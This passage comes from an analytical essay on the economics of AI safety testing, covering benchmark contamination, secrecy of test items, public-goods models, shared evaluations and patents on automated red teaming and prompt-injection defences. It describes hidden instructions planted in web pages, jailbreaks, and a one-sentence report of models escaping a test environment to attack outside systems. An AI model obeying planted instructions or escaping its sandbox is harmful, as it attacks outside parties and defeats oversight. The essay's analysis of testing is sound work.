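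OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. This supports the claim that good items are expensive, though much of the expense here was in checking the items rather than making them harder.

### From capability tests to safety tests

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from tests of coding, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. These tests matter directly for safety because developers use capability scores to decide what precautions a model needs, and OpenAI says that flawed evaluations can distort such decisions. But applying these capability results to tests of safe behaviour is an extrapolation, because those tests may not lose value in the same way.

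The extrapolation has some basis in how people build safety tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89 per cent use a fixed dataset. Developers can train on a fixed dataset, tune to it and eventually outgrow it. Yu and colleagues name contamination as a risk, but they didn't measure how many of the 210 benchmarks had leaked.

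They also found weaknesses that would remain even if no item ever leaked. Of the 210 benchmarks, 81 per cent test only for risks that the designers had already identified. Another 33 look for new examples of familiar risks, and just two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. About 79 per cent rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which ignore severity, so an agent that gives away a hotel loyalty number scores as badly as one that gives away card details. Only 34 per cent of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

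Safety tests could lose value more slowly than coding tests for one reason and more quickly for another. A memorised answer to a coding problem is no use to a customer, but an agent that has memorised the suite's planted texts is protected if a criminal reuses one of them, so part of its higher score reflects a real improvement. However, criminals can also read a public suite, assume that developers have trained against it, and write something else, whereas a coding problem doesn't change in response to being solved. For hidden instructions, the second effect seems likely to matter more.

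The cost of new items may also rise less for some safety tests. Yu and colleagues describe software that automatically turns simple attacks into more complicated ones. If that works well for hidden instructions, new items could stay fairly cheap. The software would help less with a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, because somebody has to know the right answers.

### Keeping the items secret

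The obvious remedy is to keep some test items secret so that developers can't train on them. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. For public test sets, it recommends passwords and canary strings. Canary strings are distinctive markers that help developers find test files in their training data and remove them, but this works only if developers choose to look for the markers.

Outsiders can't inspect a secret test. Anyone can look up the problem with the "get_annotation" function and see that OpenAI's complaint is fair. If the items had been secret, the same fault would have looked like a weakness in the models, and readers would have had to trust the benchmark's owner to find and admit it. Secrecy also gives an advantage to any developer the owner grants access.

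Keeping test items perfectly secret would not fully solve the problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways a model can get a score it hasn't earned, and argue that holding items out prevents only one of them, the direct leak of the items.

The material behind an item may already be public. If the suite's builder took its planted texts from attacks on security blogs, an agent may have learned those attacks from the blogs. A test that asks a model to predict which gene causes a disease becomes a memory test once researchers have found the gene and the model has trained on reports of the discovery. New items may still follow a familiar pattern, so that a model does well until someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

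Finally, a model may find the answers during the test, either on the open web or in files that testers left in its working environment. Disconnecting the environment from the internet blocks access to the web, but it doesn't remove leftover files or stop an agent that can break out. In July 2026, models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked outside systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. Because this problem depends on the particular model and run, the benchmark's developers can't rule it out in advance, so testers have to check the records of each run.

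Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. Their sample contained 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from secrecy. Secrecy also can't be expected to prevent saturation caused by real improvement in the models.

### A simulation of secret tests

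In October 2026, Dave and colleagues at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia used a simulated market to study secrecy. The market has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers, and it runs for 40 months. Each developer's model has six skills: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Every month, the developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and customers decide whether to switch. Depending on the run, either language models or simple rules make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator.

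Dave and colleagues compared five arrangements, from fully public benchmarks to fully private ones. They measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well the model satisfies the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matches. In the runs with language models, going from fully public to fully private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. In the runs with simple rules, it narrowed the gap on nine.

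Keeping test items secret can backfire, as it does with the benchmark for clinical reasoning, which is meant to reward knowledge above all. In the simulation, secret items reward a slightly different mix of skills from public ones, and on this benchmark they give more credit for reasoning and less for knowledge. The developers' models are stronger at reasoning because other benchmarks have encouraged the developers to invest in it, so the models score higher without being more useful to customers. When Dave and colleagues kept the items secret but left the mix of skills unchanged, the consistent pattern disappeared.

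The result therefore comes from an assumption about how secret items differ from public ones, and Dave and colleagues didn't test whether that assumption holds for any real benchmark. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction about any real market. It also provides little evidence about safety in particular. The two kinds of run disagreed only on the benchmark for robustness against hostile inputs, and both changes were small. Still, the simulation gives a good reason to check that secret items measure the same thing as the public items they replace.

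### Open items and open procedures

Esposito and Zhang think the choice between public and private benchmarks is too crude, and they distinguish openness about the items from openness about the procedures. They recommend keeping live items secret while publishing almost everything else: who runs the benchmark, how the items are produced, the writers' qualifications, how the operator checks for leaks and when it retires old items. They also want the operator to be independent of the developers it tests.

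They express this by extending their model:

next year's B = (1 − depreciation) × this year's B + renewal

Benchmarks depreciate faster as models become more capable and as the test items become more exposed. Publishing the items increases their exposure. Renewal rises with investment, access to experts and accountability, and publishing the testing procedures increases accountability. If the hypothetical suite starts with a validity of 30 and loses half of it each year, the builder has to add 15 a year to maintain that level. If secrecy reduced the annual loss to a fifth of the suite's validity, the builder would need to add only 6.

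Esposito and Zhang assume that open procedures help, so their model can't prove it. SWE-bench Verified is a reason not to rely too much on that assumption. Each problem had three expert reviews, which would have looked excellent in any description of procedures, but the benchmark still contained dozens of faulty tests that people found only when they examined the items again. A secret benchmark probably also needs independent reviewers who can see the live items in confidence. The operator could also publish items when it retires them, so that outsiders can check its past work. These checks add to the cost of writing new items every year, and the same model implies that private producers will spend less on this work than would be best for society.

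## Why firms may test too little, and why they test at all

When Esposito and Zhang conclude that private producers spend too little on tests, they are applying an older argument about public goods. For the invented hidden-instruction suite, which costs $5 million to build, the argument has three premises:

- Other people would gain from the suite as well as its builder.
- The builder can't charge them for it.
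- The builder's own gain is smaller than the cost.

If all of these hold, nobody builds the suite alone, even though it may be worth more than it costs. In the example, the suite is worth $4 million to each of two large developers and $1 million to each of four small ones, or $12 million in total. It costs $5 million to build, so the six would gain $7 million as a group. But a large developer that built it alone would lose $1 million, and a small one would lose $4 million.

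Any of the premises can be false. The fault may affect only one agent, the suite's builder may be able to charge for access, or one developer may have enough at stake to pay for the whole suite itself. Even if all the premises are true, the developers might still get their suite by splitting the cost.

### Splitting the bill

Suppose each of the two large developers pledges $2.5 million, and gets its money back if the pledges don't reach $5 million. Each then pays $2.5 million for a suite worth $4 million to it, and gains $1.5 million. Neither has a reason to back out, because then nobody would build the suite and it would lose that gain. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only their own decision.

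Nobody building the suite is also a Nash equilibrium. A large developer that expects no pledges from the others gains nothing by pledging half the cost, and the suite is worth less to it than the full $5 million.

This is still a milder problem than Bob and Sally had with their radio station, where whoever contributed risked paying for the whole thing. A developer that makes a refundable pledge avoids that risk and only has to believe that the other developer will pledge too. Two companies that know each other can probably trust each other to do so.

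They may still disagree about how to split the cost. Any split in which each pays less than $4 million is better for both than having no suite, so each might hold out for paying little more than $1 million. The small developers pay nothing but can still use the suite if it is public. This free riding does no harm here, because the suite still gets built and everyone can use it.

### When a test can be better or worse

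The deal works because the suite is either built in full or not built at all. The builder of a real suite can include more kinds of planted text, hire better attackers to write them, or renew them more often. Suppose instead, then, that the developers can spend any amount, and that each extra million adds less value than the one before. In these invented figures, $5 million still buys $12 million of value, and each large developer still gets a third of that value.

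| Spending | Extra value to all six developers | Extra value to one large developer |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $4.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Second | $2.7 million | $0.9 million |
| Third | $2.1 million | $0.7 million |
| Fourth | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Fifth | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Sixth | $0.9 million | $0.3 million |

Samuelson worked out how much a group should spend on something like this. According to Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, his theory took up just two and a half pages in 1954, and he added a version in diagrams a year later. With rice, one compares the cost of another bowl with what it is worth to the person who eats it. With a public good, everybody uses the same extra unit, so one has to add up what it is worth to all of them. Samuelson's condition is that the sum of everyone's marginal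 benefits should equal the marginal cost, where "marginal" means "from one more unit":

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MB₆ = MC

In the table, the marginal cost is always $1 million. The fifth million adds $1.2 million of value, so it is worth spending, but the sixth adds only $0.9 million. The best total is therefore $5 million.

A large developer deciding for itself looks only at the right-hand column. It will pay for the first million, which brings it $1.4 million, but not for the second, which brings it $0.9 million. Total spending stops at $1 million, and the group gains $3.2 million instead of $7 million.

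A promise to share the cost is now less reliable. Suppose the two large developers have again agreed to pay $2.5 million each, and one of them cuts its payment by $1 million. With the all-or-nothing suite, that cut would have ended the project. Here it makes the suite a little worse, so the developer saves $1 million and loses $0.4 million. The other developer can reason the same way, and the cuts continue until only the first million is left. To prevent this, they would need a binding contract, or at least a strong wish to stay on good terms.

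*System Reliability and Free Riding* by Varian proves a general version of this result for systems whose reliability depends on the sum of several people's efforts. If each person decides alone, total effort is always too low. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and everyone else free rides. Total effort can be even lower if people act in turn, because someone who cares a lot about reliability may hold back and leave the work to someone who cares less and will do less of it.

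I suspect most safety tests are closer to the table than to the all-or-nothing suite.

A test suite needs some minimum of software and staff to work at all, but above that minimum, its builder can nearly always save money by making it slightly worse.

### The captured share

Esposito and Zhang describe the same shortfall from the point of view of a single producer. B is again a benchmark's validity, I is the investment in it, V(B) is the value of that validity to everybody, and C(I) is the cost. The captured share, α, is the fraction of the value that the producer can turn into its own gain. Society and the producer then have different aims:

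society: maximise V(B) − C(I)

producer: maximise αV(B) − C(I)

Society should keep investing until another dollar spent adds only a dollar of value. This is Samuelson's condition again, since V is the sum of everyone's benefits. The producer receives only a fraction α of the value, so it stops once another dollar spent adds less than 1/α dollars of value. If α is a third, it stops once another dollar adds less than three dollars of value.

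A large developer that gives the invented suite away is in that position. Only the first $1 million of spending adds at least $3 million of value, so the developer spends $1 million. With an α of 0.5, it would need each million to add at least $2 million of value, and it would spend $3 million. With an α of 0.6 it would spend $4 million, and with 0.9 it would spend the full $5 million, because even the fifth million would bring it $1.08 million.

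Esposito and Zhang's fourth proposition, that private investment is too low whenever α is below 1, is right if investment can change by tiny amounts, as they assume. If investment comes in lumps, a producer that captures most of the value may invest as much as society would want. For the original all-or-nothing suite, a producer needs to capture only $5 million of the $12 million, or an α of about 0.42. It could capture almost half by charging each of the six developers just under $1 million.

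These figures include only the developers' gains. Suppose customers and strangers together gain as much as the developers do from every million spent. A large developer's share of the total gain falls from a third to a sixth, but its own gain is unchanged, so it still spends $1 million. Because the sixth million now adds $1.8 million of value, the best level of spending rises above $5 million and the shortfall grows.

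Using a single α also ignores differences between tests. The value is probably much higher for a test that protects the developer's own customers than for one that protects strangers, so a developer may test heavily for some faults and hardly at all for others.

### Whose effort counts

So far, we have assumed that everyone's spending adds to a common total, as economists traditionally had when Hirshleifer wrote *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). He compared this rule with the best-shot rule, under which only the greatest effort counts, and the weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest counts. He found that the shortage of a public good is worse under the best-shot rule than under simple addition, and considerably milder under the weakest-link rule.

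Testing methods are close to a best-shot good, where only the largest single effort counts, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to do the work. In Varian's model, the best-shot rule gives the same result as adding everyone's efforts together, because one person already does all the work when efforts are added. Hirshleifer is more pessimistic, but effort is too low in both accounts.

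The safety of agents already in use is closer to a weakest-link problem, so a developer that tests far more thoroughly than the others gains little from the extra testing. Each developer therefore matches the others, up to the point where more testing is no longer worth it to that developer. Any common level of testing from zero up to the lowest of these limits is stable. Varian thinks the highest stable level is the most likely, since everyone prefers it, and shows that it is the only possible outcome if people act in turn and can see what the others have done.

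Hirshleifer's result depends on how similar the developers are, so it is less reassuring for deployed agents than it sounds. Another invented calculation, using Varian's equations, shows this. Suppose the chance that hidden instructions do no harm is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts, and each unit of effort costs $1 million. Avoiding the harm is worth $24 million to the six developers together. In one case, each developer has $4 million at stake. In the other, the two large developers have $8 million each at stake and the four small ones have $2 million each.

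| Chance of no harm | Six equal developers | Two large and four small |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up, each decides alone | 75% | 87.5% |
| Efforts add up, best for the group | 96% | 96% |
| Smallest effort counts, each decides alone | 75% | 50% |
| Smallest effort counts, best for the group | 75% | 75% |

The weakest-link rule produces no shortage when the developers are equal, but a bigger shortage than addition does when they are unequal. A small developer with only $2 million at stake stops at 50 per cent, and the large ones can't improve on that by themselves. They would benefit from helping the small ones test, which may be one reason for a large developer to give its tests away, even if it cares only about its own losses.

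*Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) shows that the weakest-link rule is an extreme case. It also considers "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count. This seems to describe AI agents better. An unsafe agent with a thousand users exposes far fewer people than one with a hundred million, so careful testing by the big developers is worth something even if a small one does none.

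Developers also may not know how expensive testing is for their competitors. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies much the same situation, in which contributors to a weakest-link good know only their own costs. There are again several possible equilibria, and even the best is inefficient.

Experiments offer some support for the ranking of the three rules. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. They also note that people generally free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Laboratory games are only modest evidence about how large companies behave, but they are another reason not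 to treat free riding as inevitable.

### Why developers test anyway

Developers do most safety testing themselves, so they must capture some of its value. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted them by topic, and considered what the companies stood to gain from each topic through usefulness, reputation and regulation.

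The largest group, 31 papers, was about using human feedback to train models. In the best-known method, people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Another 19 papers were on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. Ten were on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations. No other topic had more than 3 papers, and none covered the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

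Firms have a strong incentive to make models more robust, because a more robust model can do jobs in which mistakes are expensive. A more cautious model may perform worse at its best, but Delaney and colleagues think the trade-off is often worthwhile. Testers also often have to improve an agent at a task to find out how dangerous it could be. The developer may learn from this how to make its agents more capable in general, which is a less comfortable benefit of evaluations.

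Delaney and colleagues expect companies with a good safety record to attract more customers and better staff, and they give Microsoft's 2023 chatbot as an example of a reputation damaged by a lack of robustness. This needn't conflict with how Chan and colleagues used the same episode, because a company can be embarrassed without losing many customers. Reputation is a weaker incentive when nobody knows whom to blame, for example when two companies' agents cause an accident together.

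Regulation gives developers a reason to produce evaluations that will satisfy officials. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues cited the EU's AI Act and a US executive order that required companies to share test results with the government. The US order has since been revoked, as Esposito and Zhang note, so it no longer provides that incentive. The law can also discourage testing. If a company has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory and an accident follows, a court may be more likely to find it negligent.

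The 80 papers are a rough guide to what companies work on. Delaney and colleagues didn't count unpublished research, and they suspect that a lot of robustness work stays unpublished because it could help attackers. Their search also didn't cover relevant Google DeepMind work on interactions between AI systems. Incentives don't explain everything, either. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, which may have more to do with that company's history and values than with profit.

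The count is also two years old, and companies' priorities have changed. Delaney and colleagues found only three papers on power-seeking, and predicted more as models became capable enough for it to matter. By August 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed deception, power-seeking and self-preservation among the things it tracked closely. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic had made better tests for such behaviour one of its alignment team's top priorities. This fits the idea that developers test for a problem once it threatens their own products, although concern for the public would also have led them to do so.

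### What developers share

Developers sometimes give away tests they could have kept. In the early days of commercial chatbots, Anthropic reported that it had released costly red-teaming material for free, and said it wanted to start a "race to the top" on safety. It also reported that others had downloaded one dataset hundreds of thousands of times. The downloads show that outsiders wanted the material, though not how many models became safer.

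In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house evaluations on models the other had already released. Each company switched off some of its external safety filters so that the tests could work. They published the results on the same day in August.

Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. These models are now out of date. Neither company claimed its comparison was precise, partly because each knew its own models better and had more access to them.

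The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic avoided free riding because each company tested the other's models in return for having its own tested. Each also seems to have gained testing it would not have done alone. Bowman and colleagues write that no single team can explore every useful idea for an evaluation. OpenAI said that many of Anthropic's tests matched its existing priorities, but that others covered areas it had looked at less, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders.

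One of OpenAI's tests shows why a borrowed test may be less useful to a developer than one it writes itself. The test checks whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user pushes against them. Human red teamers had found difficult conversations by working on particular models, and OpenAI then replayed them to other models. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the examples targeted its own models. A developer that relies on other people's tests may miss faults peculiar to its own agent, so it still has a reason to write some tests itself.

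The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, provides a more permanent arrangement. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). Members have since told each other about security flaws and shared collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols (Frontier Model Forum, *Progress Update*).

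The information that Forum members share is a club good, because a jailbreak that Google passes to Meta is no less useful to Google, and developers outside the Forum don't get it. The members have good reason to keep this information from the public, since a list of working jailbreaks would help criminals. But if the safety of deployed agents is close to a weakest-link good, developers outside the Forum may need the list most.

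The sharing is also voluntary (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*), so a member could receive more information than it shares. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing, which suggests that firms still see risks in it.

### Too little testing, or testing of what sells?

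If developers test for the faults that cost them money, they might test a great deal and still leave important gaps. Esposito and Zhang argue that firms produce too few independent benchmarks and too many that make their own products look good.

They add the second failure to their model by letting a firm influence how much each test item counts:

weight = original weight + λ × influence × advantage

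Here λ measures how easily outsiders can sway the benchmark's design, and "advantage" is positive for items on which the firm does well. A firm gains more from trying to sway the design when a good score is worth more and when the design is easier to sway. It rarely needs to change the weights openly, because it can get the same effect through the choice of items. Suppose one of the invented developers has an agent that ignores instructions in white text but obeys those in image captions. If that developer helps write the suite, it benefits from filling the suite with white-text tests.

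A flattering benchmark can bring its producer more than it is worth to society, because some of the producer's gain is business taken from competitors with better products. The producer then invests too much in such testing, and paying firms to do more of it would increase the overinvestment. The captured-share model omits this case because it assumes that α is below 1, whereas here α is in effect above 1.

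Delaney and colleagues raise a similar worry about safety evaluations. Companies may prefer to develop their own so that they can shape them. Sometimes they have good reasons, such as knowing technical details that outsiders don't, but they also have an incentive to design tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to support work on evaluations regardless of how much companies are doing. Hiring outside evaluators only partly solves the problem if companies prefer lenient ones.

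The evidence that firms run a skewed mix of tests is somewhat better than the evidence that they test too little overall. The 80 papers were concentrated on topics with commercial benefits, though interpretability is a partial exception, and firms have fairly clear incentives to choose easy tests. It is harder to show that firms test too little, because that requires knowing how much testing would be right.

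Neither Esposito and Zhang nor Delaney and colleagues measure that gap. Esposito and Zhang assume a value for α between 0 and 1 without estimating it, and they acknowledge that their wage data don't show what difficult benchmarks are worth to society. Delaney and colleagues' paper counts can't show whether ten papers on robustness were too few. Measuring the gap would require knowing what developers spend on each kind of test and what further testing would be worth to everyone affected.

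Asking the beneficiaries how much they value testing would not be enough because, as Samuelson warned, people have a selfish interest in pretending to want a public good less than they do. If the six invented developers had to pay for the suite in proportion to what they said it was worth to them, a large one could cut its bill by claiming to value it at $1 million. Researchers could instead count the faults that outsiders find in models that developers have already tested. That would show where testing had not been thorough, but researchers would still have to estimate the harm from each fault and the cost of finding it earlier.

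## How firms keep the benefits: patents, trade secrets and control of access

A test's producer can capture more of its value by restricting access and charging for it. The builder of the hypothetical hidden-instruction suite could patent its method, keep the planted texts secret, or require customers to sign confidentiality agreements. It could also run the suite on its own computers and sell only the results. An agent's developer can restrict access too, because it decides who may test the agent and on what terms.

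| Means | What it protects | For how long | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | A method or system, as the patent's claims define it | Usually 20 years from filing | A description that a skilled reader could follow |
| Trade secret | Valuable information, such as test items or findings | As long as it stays secret | Nothing |
| Confidentiality agreement | Whatever one party shows the other | As long as the contract provides | Nothing, unless the parties agree |
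| Terms of use | A service, by limiting what its users may do | Mainly while they use the service | The terms, and the model's answers |
| Held-out items | A benchmark's questions and answers | Until they leak or the owner retires them | Scores, and often the procedure |

A patent is the only one of these that obliges the owner to publish. In return, the owner can stop others from using the invention, even someone who thought of it independently. Trade-secret law is weaker in that respect. If a competitor writes its own booking tasks with its own white text, the builder has no complaint, though it does if an employee walks out with the files. (Copyright also covers the suite's code and the wording of its items, but not the idea of hiding instructions in a web page.)

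### Patents on red teaming and defences

Firms patent methods for AI safety testing. In February 2022, DeepMind published a way to automate red teaming (DeepMind, 2022). Paying people to find a model's failures is effective, but the expense limits the number and variety of failures they find. DeepMind's researchers instead had one language model write test questions for another, and used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick out the harmful answers.

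A later US patent application, *Performance of a Neural Network Using Automatically Uncovered Failure Cases* (2023), covers what looks like the same method. Its first claim has just three steps: one neural network generates test inputs, a target network responds to them, and the system identifies the inputs whose responses fail some criterion. Further claims cover showing the generator some of the inputs that have already caused failures, or training it to produce more of them, with a reward for variety so that it doesn't keep producing similar ones. The developer can then use the failures to adjust the target.

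The application appears to have succeeded. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2025* lists a patent with nearly the same title, number 12,327,421, issued on 10 June 2025. Patent offices often make applicants narrow their claims, so the granted version may cover less. If it is as broad as the original, a builder who used one model to write planted texts and another to check whether the agent obeyed them would be carrying out all three steps. That builder might need permission to use the method in the United States, even though its description is public.

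The second patent, *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input* (Cefalu, McHugh and Heichman, 2026), was granted in April 2026 and covers a defence against hidden instructions. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The patented system tags instructions in the input as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source and represents the two types with different sets of tokens. It then removes the untrusted instructions so that only the trusted ones influence the model. One of the narrower claims adds training that penalises the model for following any instruction from an untrusted sequence.

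The inventors compare one version of their method to a safeguard in the Burroughs 5000, a 1961 computer that marked each word of its memory as code or data and would not run data as code. They also consider attacks through pictures, such as a photograph of a knot in a rope that a model might interpret as the word "not".

On the hotel page, such a system would ideally tag the user's request as trusted and the page's text as untrusted, then delete the white line before the model could act on it. It is less clear whether the patent covers this case, because in most of its examples the user is the untrusted party and the trusted instructions come from the company that runs the service. The main difficulty is deciding which parts of a web page are instructions, and the patent's description gives no success rates.

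Preamble, a Pittsburgh start-up, had announced an earlier patent on the same subject in October 2024. According to Preamble (2024), it gave the company exclusive rights to mitigate prompt injection or to license its method of doing so. The 2026 patent, at least, is much narrower than that description, which could be read as covering every method of mitigation. Infringing a claim requires using every element of it, and the main claim includes both the tags and the removal of untrusted instructions. A developer that left the page's text in place and trained its agent to ignore any instructions in it would seem not to infringe that claim.

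The patent also wouldn't stop anyone from running the suite, because testing an agent for this weakness doesn't use the claimed defence. It could restrict only one way of fixing the agent afterwards.

The third patent, HiddenLayer's *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier*, describes an "analysis engine" that receives a prompt on its way to a model, assesses whether it is malicious, and sends the result to another program. Patent Leaderboard's *Kwesi Cappel*, a page on one of the inventors, dates the patent to March 2025. HiddenLayer sells security software. Writing on the company's site in October, Pearcy (2025) called its portfolio, then 25 granted patents, the foundation of its product lines, which include automated red teaming.

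More patent claims may follow. Piper Rudnick's *Systems and Methods for the Red Team of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a pending application in Argentina, describes a grid that pairs themes from a particular field with ways of interacting with a model. Developers also hold relevant patents. GreyB, a patent research firm, lists 39 belonging to Anthropic, including some on detecting adversarial attacks or training systems to avoid them. The earliest were filed in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, so it presumably bought some of them.

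These documents show what firms have claimed, but they are poor evidence that anybody has been excluded. None of the owners is known to have sued anyone over these patents or used them to stop a safety test. Licences are often confidential, so some firms may be paying for them without disclosing it, but a company can also collect patents to impress investors or to retaliate if a competitor sues.

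A patent also doesn't reveal everything an outsider would want. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), from the intellectual property blog The IPKat, reports that OpenAI had relied on trade secrets before it started patenting uses of its language models. It notes that a patent need not include a model's code, and that OpenAI's patents describe the architecture and training only broadly. A company can therefore patent the outline of a test and keep the planted texts secret.

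### Selling a test without giving it away

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes a problem for owners who want to sell secret information. A buyer can't tell what the information is worth until she has it, and by then she no longer needs to pay for it.

Suppose the builder offers the suite to a large developer for $4 million. The developer should not pay that much for poor planted texts, and it has only the builder's word for their quality, so it reasonably asks to see them first. But if the texts are good, its engineers can then remember the cleverest ones and write something similar.

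A patent on the method would let the builder show it to buyers and still stop them from using it, but most of the suite's value lies in the particular texts. The builder could ask for a confidentiality agreement, but the developer may be reluctant to sign one because it could already be working on similar attacks and would later have trouble proving that they were its own. The builder could also show a sample of ten texts, though the developer would have to trust that the other ninety were as good.

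Selling testing as a service probably works best. The builder keeps the test suite, runs it on the developer's agent and reports the score. The developer can then judge the product by its results, which explains why an outside tester might prefer to sell evaluations rather than the test items.

It doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer's engineers can't fix anything from a score alone. They need to see the texts that fooled the agent. If 20 of 100 texts succeeded, the builder has to reveal those 20, which are its most valuable. The developer can then train on them before the next test, so a more useful report uses up the builder's held-out items faster.

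Individual faults are hard to sell for a different reason. A stranger who offers to tell a developer about a serious weakness in return for money sounds like a blackmailer. Bug bounties avoid this problem because the developer announces in advance what it will pay for different kinds of fault. It also promises to judge reports fairly, so a researcher can describe the fault before being paid. She still has to trust the developer, but cheating her would damage its reputation among researchers, who might then sell to criminals instead.

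### What an owner would charge

Suppose the builder has solved these problems and can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. It is an outside company with no agent of its own, and it has spent the hypothetical $5 million. The suite is still worth $4 million to each of the two large developers and $1 million to each of the four small ones. The price must be a few dollars below those values to make buying worthwhile, but the table omits this difference.

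| Price | Buyers | Owner's revenue | Owner's profit | Value in use | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 6 | $0 | −$5 million | $12 million | $7 million |
| $1 million | 6 | $6 million | $1 million | $12 million | $7 million |
| $4 million | 2 | $8 million | $3 million | $8 million | $3 million |
| What it is worth to each | 6 | $12 million | $7 million | $12 million | $7 million |

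As before, the owner's best single price is $4 million, which shuts out the four small developers. Together they lose $4 million of value that nobody else gains, which economists call a deadweight loss.

The result would be different with more small developers. With seven of them, a price of $1 million would bring in $9 million from nine buyers, more than the $8 million from selling only to the two large ones, so the owner would serve everybody. Exclusion is therefore a bigger danger in a market with a few rich buyers and only a handful of poor ones, which roughly describes frontier AI.

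Excluding small developers can be better than forcing the owner to lower the price. If the suite had cost $7 million, sales at $4 million would have covered the cost, but sales at $1 million would not. An owner forced to charge the lower price would not have built the suite, so the large developers would have gone without it too. At a cost of $5 million, this defence of the high price fails, because the owner could make a profit at either price.

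In the last row of the table, the suite's owner avoids the waste by charging each developer what the suite is worth to that developer. Software companies do something similar when they charge large firms more than small ones. The owner could base the price on a developer's revenue, which is a fair guide to how much the developer has to lose. The owner would also have to stop small developers from passing the suite on to large ones, which is easier if it sells test runs rather than copies of the suite.

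A developer that owned the suite might be less willing to share it than an outside company would be. If the suite made its agents visibly safer than its competitors' agents, that advantage might earn it more than selling them access. In that case, no price a small developer could afford would persuade it to share.

### Whether exclusion slows later work

Other people also build on tests. A researcher with access to the hidden-instruction suite might notice that agents fall for polite requests more often than threats, and devise a better defence. If the owner denies her access, that defence may be developed late or never, and the sums above don't include that loss.

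No one has measured this effect well for AI testing. One of the clearest comparisons comes from genetics, where a private company, Celera, and the public Human Genome Project sequenced the human genome at about the same time. The public project put its sequences online for anyone to use. Celera let academics use its data for free in non-commercial research but restricted redistribution, and it required commercial users to negotiate a licence. Its restrictions on a gene lasted only until the public project sequenced that gene too, and the project had sequenced all of these genes by the end of 2003.

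Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera had held in this way with genes that had always been public. She measured how much scientists later published about links between each gene and human traits or diseases, and whether anyone developed a diagnostic test based on it. Celera's restrictions reduced this research and product development by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. She also followed the same genes over time and found more research on them after the restrictions ended, which makes it less likely that the gap arose only because Celera's genes were less interesting.

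Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) then studied gene patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* and came to a different result. Using two methods, they found that patents had on average no important effect on later research and products. The first method compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Because the patent office might have approved the more promising applications, the second used the fact that some examiners are more lenient than others. If it is largely luck which examiner gets an application, genes that went to a lenient one should be much like the rest, except that they are more likely to be patented.

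The two findings are compatible because patents and restrictive contracts affect access differently. A patent makes the gene's sequence public, and scientists could often work on a patented gene without anyone objecting, whereas Celera's users had to accept its terms to get the data. This could explain why the findings differ, although neither study isolates the effect.

If the pattern carries over to AI, which is far from certain, terms of use and secret datasets deserve more concern than patents. Held-out test items are a special case because, unlike gene sequences, they become less useful once developers can train on them. Some of the later work that secrecy prevents would therefore have relied on a weakened test. Both studies also start from genes that somebody had already sequenced, so they don't show how many tests would go unbuilt without the prospect of charging for them.

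### Access for some

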